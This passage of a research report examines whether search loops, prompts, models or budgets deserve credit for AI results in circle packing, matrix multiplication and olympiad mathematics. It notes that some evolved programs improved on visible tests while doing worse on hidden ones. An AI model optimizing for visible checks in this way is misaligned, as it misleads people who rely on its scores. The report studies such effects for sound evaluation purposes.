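| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.93751 | 2.93957 |
| CodeEvolve | GPT-4.1 | 2.93685 | 2.93957 |
| CodeEvolve | gpt-oss-20B | 2.93145 | 2.93535 |
| OpenEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.84897 | 2.93156 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.53205 | 2.69473 |

Changing the model moved the average by at most 0.007, while changing the scaffold moved it by as much as 0.405. There are two problems with treating this as overwhelming evidence that the scaffold deserves the credit.

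Four of the five models reached exactly the same best total, 2.93957, and so did gpt-oss-20B when it was allowed to run for longer. Berthold and colleagues got the same total from general-purpose solvers. This is probably the best possible packing, or very close to it. Since every model reached the same total, the scores can't show how far apart the models are.

The comparison of scaffolds may also be unfair to CodeEvolve's competitors. CodeEvolve's developers ran all three systems with nearly the same settings, which may favor CodeEvolve. Their best total from ShinkaEvolve with 26 circles was 2.616, well below what Gideoni and colleagues reached with other models and ShinkaEvolve's default prompt.

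Harder problems showed clearer differences between the models, but the same model was not always better. When the task was to fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models reached a side length of 3.938, against 4.028 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. On the autocorrelation problem, where lower is also better, Qwen reached 1.513 and the Gemini mixture 1.554. AlphaEvolve had reached 1.5053 with the older Gemini 2.0 models. Newer models from the same family did worse in a different scaffold, so something else in AlphaEvolve must have mattered, whether the loop, the prompts or a larger budget.

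As in the mathematicians' experiment, the cheaper model needed roughly twice as many calls but cost much less overall. With 26 circles, Qwen beat AlphaEvolve's total after about 900 calls, costing about $6, while the Gemini mixture took about 400 calls, costing about $35.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

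Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general form of such a method with *r* multiplications:

*AB* = *L*₁(*A*) *R*₁(*B*) *P*₁ + … + *L*ᵣ(*A*) *R*ᵣ(*B*) *P*ᵣ.

Each *L*ₛ(*A*) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of *A*, each *R*ₛ(*B*) is a weighted sum of the entries of *B*, and each *P*ₛ is a fixed 4×4 matrix. Only the products of *L*ₛ(*A*) and *R*ₛ(*B*) count as multiplications. For *r* = 48, a solution is a set of 2,304 coefficients that satisfies 4,096 equations exactly. A computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly, but finding one is very hard.

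AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that picks random coefficients, measures the error and reduces it step by step with Adam, a common optimization method. In the published record of changes, the lines the model replaced already used complex numbers, so people had decided to search among complex numbers. People also wrote an evaluator that rounds each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the final check is exact, and the prompt included an instruction to aim for coefficients close to those values.

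Over 15 successive mutations, the model switched to a different version of Adam, added random noise to help the search explore, and added a penalty that pulled coefficients towards integers and half-integers. Novikov and colleagues call these changes "highly non-trivial". The improved optimizer, rather than the model itself, then found the 48 products. The missing test is to run the original optimizer from many more random starts, with as much computing as the whole AlphaEvolve run used. If that also found a method with 48 multiplications, the model would deserve much less credit.

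Google DeepMind described the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method "in this setting" after 56 years. The qualifier matters. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple mathematics software, points out that Abraham Waksman needed only 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman's method requires division by 2, which Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) made unnecessary. But both methods assume that *xy* = *yx* for all entries, which is true of numbers but not of blocks of a larger matrix. Neither can therefore be applied recursively to large matrices, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning and no language model, had found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

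Even with these qualifications, AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) that another publication had already announced a similar result.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method. For any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*, replacing *A* with *U*⁻¹*AV* and *B* with *V*⁻¹*BW* turns the product into *U*⁻¹(*AB*)*W*, from which *AB* is easy to recover. This changes a method's coefficients but not the number of multiplications. They found a choice of *U*, *V* and *W* that turned AlphaEvolve's coefficients into ordinary fractions. The complex numbers apparently helped the search but weren't necessary for the result. Dumas and colleagues started from AlphaEvolve's method, so their success is little evidence of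 whether they could have reached 48 multiplications without it.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) later made the method more practical by reducing the additions and other operations that take little compute to 204. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) studied the method in relation to flip graphs, which researchers use to search for matrix multiplication methods without a language model. A flip rewrites two terms that share a factor, producing another method of the same length. The paper proves that no flip is possible from any member of an infinite family of 48-term methods derived from this one. A search that moved only by flips among 48-term methods could therefore never reach them, which may help to explain why some other approaches had missed them. As of August 2026,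 Epoch AI still listed a method with 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an unsolved problem.

The result had little effect on the theoretical question of how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply *n* × *n* matrices must grow with *n*. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lower limit of the powers of *n* that suffice. Strassen's method gives an upper bound on ω of about 2.807, and applying the 48-multiplication method recursively gives about 2.792. More abstract methods had already lowered the bound to 2.371339 when Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it to 2.371177. They achieved this improvement of 0.000162 by reformulating the underlying optimization problem, designing a new algorithm for it and then refining that algorithm with AlphaEvolve.

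OpenAI's AI then proved a far stronger bound, ω ≤ 9/4, in October 2026. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) has since given another version of the proof. In November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The October proof uses abstract reasoning about all possible methods and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so it doesn't improve on the record of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

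## Comparing the search loop with simpler methods at the same cost

The ablations in the AlphaEvolve white paper show that the system does worse without its search loop, but not that the loop was the best use of the available compute. Removing a loop usually reduces the compute needed for each attempt, because the prompt no longer has to include earlier programs. If the number of attempts stays the same, the system without the loop uses less compute in total, which may explain part of its worse performance.

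Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used logs from three open-source search loops on five tasks to compare how many tokens each program takes. Each new program from a loop took about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, including retries. A program the model wrote from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000. The average ratio was nearly six to one, so a test that allows each method 1,000 programs gives the simpler method about a sixth of the tokens.

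An equal-budget baseline avoids this problem. It is a complete, simpler method run on the same task with up to the same budget as the full system. Developers design the parts of a system to work together, so a version with one part missing may do badly even where a simple method would do well. Using a complete method as the baseline avoids this problem too. If the baseline matches the full system, the system's extra parts were not necessary for the result.

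### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in February 2026. They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and allowed each method $20 of model calls per problem. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so they used ShinkaEvolve, which also keeps an archive of programs and chooses which ones to build on. The two baselines were much simpler:

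- Independent sampling uses the same prompt for every attempt.
- In sequential conditioned sampling, the model first writes 20 programs. Each prompt for the next 20 includes three programs, with their scores, picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. After ten batches the process starts again from nothing.

Neither baseline selects for high-scoring programs while it is running. The evaluator only picks the best one at the end. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little expert knowledge. In the table, an arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

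| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
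| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied with it on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. These results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's archive and its rules for choosing parents added little. They are weaker evidence against loops in general, because sequential sampling is itself a simple loop and did better than independent sampling.

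In circle packing, where the goal is to maximize the sum of the circles' radii, independent sampling reached 2.632 with only the model, the evaluator and many attempts. ShinkaEvolve's search loop added about 0.004. That gain is tiny, but it raised the total above the 2.634 that people had reached before AlphaEvolve.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so luck could have decided the results in several rows. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how misleading single runs can be in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran three search loops 40 times each on Cloudcast, a task where the goal is to find a cheap plan for broadcasting data. The loop called EvoX ranked last of the three on the average result of a single run, but first on the best result from 40 runs.

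The prompt also affected the comparison. The expert hints that had helped ShinkaEvolve on circle packing lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's total within 1,000 samples when it was given a ready-made function for calculating the largest possible radii. A developer who runs a new loop on a carefully adjusted prompt and compares the result with someone else's published score may therefore credit the loop with a gain that came from the prompt.

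AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres on the kissing number problem and none of the others got past 438, but we can't tell from this comparison whether its loop, its budget or its background knowledge made the difference. Its budget was probably far larger than $20, and it had more expert knowledge to work with. Mathematicians already knew how to place 592 spheres, so nearly all of the gap is between what was already in the literature and a $20 run that started from almost nothing. At equal cost, ShinkaEvolve's loop found fewer spheres than independent sampling did.

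### Restating the uncertainty inequality

All four methods got the same answer on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests they had reached the best answer the problem's formulation allowed. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by changing the formulation.

For a function *f*, let *A*(*f*) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. Let *f̂* be the Fourier transform of *f*, which describes *f* as a combination of waves. The inequality says that *A*(*f*) and *A*(*f̂*) cannot both be very small:

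*A*(*f*) · *A*(*f̂*) ≥ *C*

for every nonzero even function *f* with *f*(0) ≤ 0 and *f̂*(0) ≤ 0. The problem is to find the largest constant *C* for which this is true. Any single function that meets the conditions gives an upper bound on *C*, so a program can search for functions that make the product small.

It needs a family of functions to search through. Earlier mathematicians had used

*f*(*x*) = [ α₀*H*₀(*z*) + α₁*H*₄(*z*) + α₂*H*₈(*z*) + α₃*H*₁₂(*z*) ] e^(−π*x*²), with *z* = √(2π) *x*,

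where the *H*s are standard polynomials known as Hermite polynomials and the program chooses the αs so that *f*(0) = 0. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is just *A*(*f*)². The mathematicians obtained 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve used the same family and lowered the bound to 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. Most of the credit belongs to the people who changed the formulation, since the choice of search method hardly mattered afterwards. In these systems the model cannot change the formulation, because it is part of the evaluator.

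They also restricted the allowed solutions to three other problems and found that all the methods then did worse by similar amounts. This is less informative, because restricting the solutions can never improve the best one. One of the figures looks wrong. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods reportedly reached a total of 2.514, but the simple grid with a 26th circle in a gap obeys that limit and totals 2.541. Either two digits were swapped or every method missed an easy solution.

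Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, hit a similar limit on the problem of sums and differences of sets. Every method they tried stopped at 1.1095, the same value as ShinkaEvolve. The starting program searched only integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain integers in the millions. When they removed that program, told the model that the known solution was sparse, and switched to another model, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. They made these three changes together, but the hint about sparsity probably mattered a good deal.

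### Evolved scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

A search loop can also look for better scaffolds, which are ways of using a model to answer questions. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, another system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design scaffolds for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call the model up to ten times per question. The researchers compared these scaffolds with majority voting, which runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

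The searches chose their scaffolds using the 2024 competition. On the 2025 questions, all the chosen scaffolds did worse than majority voting. Their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, compared with about five for majority voting. This suggests that the 2025 questions were somewhat harder, but that the added difficulty explains only part of the scaffolds' drop.

The rest was probably luck in the selection. Each search tested its scaffolds on 30 questions, three times each. Based on the paper's figures, a scaffold's measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across such tests. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about five points above its true accuracy. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were indistinguishable.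 Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing one let independent sampling find a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten, with no change to how the model proposed scaffolds.

The baselines also did well on other tasks. One test compared them with AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Both baselines needed an extra step that let the model fix its errors, because its first programs almost never ran. On ten programming problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

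### Sampling, refinement and archives

Studies from later in 2026 agree that elaborate archives add little, but several find that building on earlier programs is worthwhile.

Beck and colleagues tested about the simplest loop that does this. Their method, Hill Sampling, prompts the model for many edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, it packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits each, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. Hill Sampling also beat repeated edits to the original program, which never build on an improvement. On the Erdős problem, none of the variations tested helped, whether keeping several good programs, choosing deliberately varied ones or running separate populations. The researchers matched the methods by the number of model responses, so the comparison doesn't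 account for differences in prompt length.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, about $4 worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all 40 ALE-Bench problems. They published their predictions before the runs. In one method, refinement, the model is given its best program and the test results, and tries to improve the program. FlashEvolve, their own system, adds rules about when to stop and restart.

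| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (their version) | 27 | 1402 |
| One long chain of refinements | 36 | 1458 |
| Many short chains, each from scratch | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve again had similar scores. Short chains of refinement beat both by more than 130 points, and FlashEvolve's extra rules made no clear difference. ShinkaEvolve's archive filled almost half of each prompt with other programs, which left fewer tokens for writing new ones. It had other problems too, since it still trailed FlashEvolve by 108 points in a related test that gave it twice as many tokens.

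Some of the credit for refinement belongs to the evaluator, because its error messages help the model repair programs. In the short chains, the model fully repaired a partly failing program on the next turn 52% of the time when it saw detailed test results, compared with 36% when it saw only the score and the number of tests passed. The effect on final scores was too small to be sure of. The advantage of refinement also varied between models. With GPT-5.2, refinement scored 78 points higher than independent sampling, while with Gemini 3 Flash all five methods finished within 42 points of one another.

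Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test, with 30 search procedures, four models, three mathematical problems and more than 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline always edits the best program so far, as Hill Sampling does. After correcting for the number of procedures tested, they found none that was reliably better across all the models and problems. The procedure that did best chose a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. The complete OpenEvolve design, with its archive and separate populations, came last. Some additions helped on particular problems, especially Heilbronn triangles.

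Oved and colleagues also found that a search loop did better on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With GPT-5 mini and equal token cost, the three loops beat independent sampling by 23% to 28% on this problem, but their advantage on the other four tasks was never more than 5%. The largest advantage in the original logs, a factor of five on a scheduling task, came from a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. That advantage almost disappeared when the researchers excluded such programs.

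Percentages are a poor measure of evolution's advantage, which they conclude "largely vanishes". On circle packing, EvoX beat independent sampling by only 4%. EvoX's best total, even with a larger budget, was 2.636, so independent sampling cannot have got much beyond 2.55, which is barely better than the simple grid. A 4% gap can separate a record from an answer anyone could work out by hand. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 by independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so how much a loop adds to sampling probably depends heavily on the model and prompt.

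A further test by Oved and colleagues supports this. On the three engineering tasks, the loops' average advantage with the same number of tokens was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also point out that independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while the loops were still getting better. A test with a small budget may therefore underestimate what a loop can do in the long runs that AlphaEvolve's developers can carry out.

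*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that manage mobile networks. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone improved little after the first few attempts, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. But the study matched only the number of proposals, so the evolutionary runs may well have used more tokens.

### Reading a search record

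Comparing final scores shows only whether a loop helped, so finding out what it did requires looking at the programs it produced along the way. Pelleriti and colleagues collected the complete records of 121 runs of 100 rounds each, covering four systems, five models and 16 tasks. Each record contains every program, its score, the prompt that produced it and the earlier program it came from.

The line of descent from the first program to the best one typically had only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so most of them did not contribute directly to the best one. The loop may still deserve credit for choosing the few that did.

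The next thing to check is what kind of change improved the score. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine overlapping types:

- tuning of numerical settings
- local refinement of a routine
- replacement of a core algorithm
- addition of a new component
- faster code for the same job
- bug fixes
- removal of code
- reorganization that leaves behavior unchanged
- adding or removing an external library

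Tuning was the most common type of edit. Changes of library were the most likely to raise the score, with 3.58 times the odds of an improvement, followed by faster code (1.61) and new core algorithms (1.55). The library figure is based on only 104 edits, and library changes were the only type whose labels did not agree well with a human reviewer's. When a new library improves the score, the model deserves credit for choosing it and using it properly, but people wrote the optimization routines inside it. A new core algorithm is better evidence of the model's own contribution, although the algorithm may have been in its training data.

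The records also show that about 30% of the lines the model added restored something an earlier edit had deleted, typically five rounds before. In one run on Heilbronn triangles, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back, deleted it again and then restored it. According to an appendix, the 30% includes lines with different numbers or trivial changes to comments or spacing, although the main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones. Restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it was a mistake. Still, the share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the loops kept poor track of what they had already tried.

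Repeating a successful step shows how much it depended on luck. For 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always worked but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, which seems too generous. On circle packing, 76% of AlphaEvolve's total would be about 2.0, far below the simple grid. A more useful measure would be how often the new programs beat the program they were meant to improve. If the usual result is so much worse, some of the credit for a breakthrough belongs to the number of attempts and to the evaluator that selected the exceptional one.

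A higher score on the visible tests may not mean the program is better. The researchers rescored 30 runs from the programming tasks on hidden tests. In nine of them, the final program did better than the first on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's score on the hidden tests rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

The last check separates the structure of a program from its numerical settings. If a program has structure *s* and settings θ, its score is *f*(*s*(θ)). Pelleriti and colleagues define the tuning gap as

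Δ(*s*) = *f*\* − max_θ *f*(*s*(θ)),

where *f*\* is the best score of the whole run and the maximum is over all the settings for that fixed structure. A large gap means that later changes to the structure mattered. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have been enough.

To estimate the gap, the paper tuned programs from the middle of runs. A language model picked the settings worth changing, typically six, and suggested a range for each. A standard method called Bayesian optimization then tried 24 combinations, using the results so far to choose the next one. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the paper also compares the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In one run on Heilbronn triangles, the loop reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run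 gave 0.886.

For these mathematical tasks, an ordinary optimizer could have done most of the later rounds' work with 24 evaluations. It would still have needed a program structure to tune, which the model and the loop had produced together in the earlier rounds. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend publishing the tuned score of an earlier program alongside the final result, so that readers can see how much the rest of the run added.

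## Counting the attempts behind an olympiad score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants work alone in two sessions of four and a half hours, and every answer must be a proof. An AI system can write hundreds of proofs in that time and submit only the best one. Two systems with the same score may therefore use language models of very different ability.

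### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

For a single problem, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

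Researchers don't know *p* in advance, so they make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the number of correct ones, *c*. They then work out what fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain no correct one, and subtract it from 1:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one correct attempt out of four, the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

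The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives the chance of solving a single problem within *k* attempts, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. Applying it to an average success rate can give a figure that is far too high when the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and can never solve the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 99% of the problems within 500 attempts, but it will solve only about half. The formula fails because attempts on a problem drawn from the whole set are not independent. Each failure makes it more likely that the model can't solve the problem, and after 100 failures the chance that it can falls from 50% to about 12%.

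Nvidia's system for the 2026 olympiad, which uses several versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, shows the same effect. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tested it on 30 other problems. With 128 attempts per problem, one version of the model wrote proofs that the system's verifier accepted for 13 of the 30, and the top-ranked proofs earned a total of 135 marks out of 210. Another 128 attempts per problem by the same version added one problem and raised the total to 139. When a differently trained version made 64 attempts per problem instead, using about as many tokens, it added two problems and raised the total to 159.

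### Choosing which answer to submit

Pass@*k* measures coverage, which is whether at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A contest score also depends on selection, which is choosing the answer to submit.

A system with a perfect checker solves every problem for which at least one of its attempts is correct, because the checker can identify that attempt. Lean is such a checker for formal proofs, like those AlphaProof wrote when Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

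Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same text. When the answer is a number, voting helps only if the right number is the most common one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win, even though the chance that at least one attempt is right approaches 100%.

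The remaining option for written proofs is to use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge accepts a correct proof with probability *a* and an incorrect one with probability *b*, and the system submits the first proof that the judge accepts. That proof is correct with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *p* is 1%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 5%, the result is 15%, however many attempts the system makes. Lowering *b* to 0.1% raises it to 90%. A very strict judge is therefore valuable even if it rejects many correct proofs. Nvidia's system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments, from two versions of the model, gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 proofs, graded by a separate jury of models from other companies, this rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones.

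### The gold-medal scores of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with complete solutions to the same five problems. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold medals, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind arranged for IMO coordinators to grade its proofs, while OpenAI did not enter and instead organized its own test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* gives OpenAI's account of its test. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a collection of reactions, quotes both companies' announcements.

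| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased general reasoning model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Same limit |
| Help | No internet, code or other tools | A collection of solutions to other problems, and general hints |
| Attempts in parallel | Not disclosed | Several, number not disclosed |
| How it chose the final proof | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
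| Computing | "Substantial", no figure | No figure |
| Graders | Three former medalists | IMO coordinators |

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described the company's system as "a next-word prediction machine" with "no tools no nothing", in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This rules out a calculator or a proof checker, but it would be true whether the model wrote each proof once or was run a thousand times and judged its own proofs to choose one.

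The IMO itself could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or the absence of human involvement, according to a statement by its president, Gregor Dolinar, quoted in The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the company's results. But sragavan99 (2025), who attended the event, objects in the blog post *IMO 2025* that consulting a few individual graders is not the same as going through the contest's full official process. The marks are probably right, since the proofs are public and anyone can check them, but readers cannot tell from a proof's grade how many others the system discarded. In April 2026, *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) still described the training behind these results as largely undisclosed.

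The mathematician Terence Tao explained on Mastodon why these details matter by imagining different rules for a human team. The team leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or let all six students work together. The leader could also offer hints, submit only the best of their solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that could not win a bronze medal under normal rules might reach gold under some of these. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing scores unless someone other than the competitors has set the test conditions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* similarly likens choosing the best of several AI solutions to having students work separately and then submit the best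 answer among them.

Tao's argument is about what a score means, so it does not reduce the value of a correct proof. The number of drafts the system threw away matters little to someone who wants a theorem proved, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model can do, because the more drafts the system made, the less reliable each one needed to be.

### Public models on the 2025 problems

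In *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the same six problems to public models and described the conditions in full. For each problem, each model wrote 32 proofs and then judged a knockout tournament between them, which takes 31 comparisons. Human graders marked the winning proof. The researchers repeated the process four times and averaged the scores.

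| Model | Points out of 42 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 | $15 |

A bronze medal required 19 points, so none of these models would have won one. A grader who looked at some of the discarded proofs estimated that without selection, the models would have scored below 10%, or about 4 points. This is only one person's impression of a sample, but if it is roughly right, most of GPT-5's 16 points came from selection.

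Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got far more out of three of the same models. In their procedure, a single model plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions that stress rigor over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. Acting as the verifier, it lists every error and gap it can find.
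4. Optionally, it goes through the list and removes mistaken objections.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The software accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up on one that keeps having serious errors.

This procedure solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. (The paper gives the result as 85.7%, which would be 36 points, but five complete solutions are worth 35.) MathArena tested the same models, so a better model cannot explain the improvement. Huang and Yang conclude that the comparison isolates the contribution of their pipeline, but it also includes the effect of a different budget. They ran the procedure "some number of times" per problem and do not give the number, so it could have used far more tokens than MathArena's 32 proofs and tournament.

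Part of the improvement probably came from letting the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and it nearly always ran out during the first step. The second step gave it another 32,768. People also gave the model hints for its first solutions to problems 1 and 2, suggesting induction and analytic geometry respectively. Gemini later solved both without hints, but needed more computation.

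A 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code, provides better evidence for the procedure. MathArena ran that code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. The two runs still had different budgets, but the problems were new and Huang and Yang did not run the test.

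All three of Huang and Yang's models failed on the sixth olympiad problem even with checking, as did OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems, and every model in MathArena's test scored zero on it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the contest had five fairly accessible problems and one very hard one. A system that solved only those five scored 35, whether it solved them easily or barely. *MaxProof*, a later method that also chooses among many proofs by tournament, scored 35 on the same contest too. These equal scores are therefore poor evidence that the systems were equally good.

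### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies announced scores of 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports. The companies received the problems after the students took the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Other developers published results on the same problems, using very different amounts of software around the model.

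| System | Score | What surrounded the model | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote, dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Internal scaffold with tools | Not given |
| Huawei, Celia | 42 | Contest-specific agent with tools | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 42 | No scaffold or tools | 4, all judged |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30 | Search, verification and refinement | 384 at first, then up to 192 per round |

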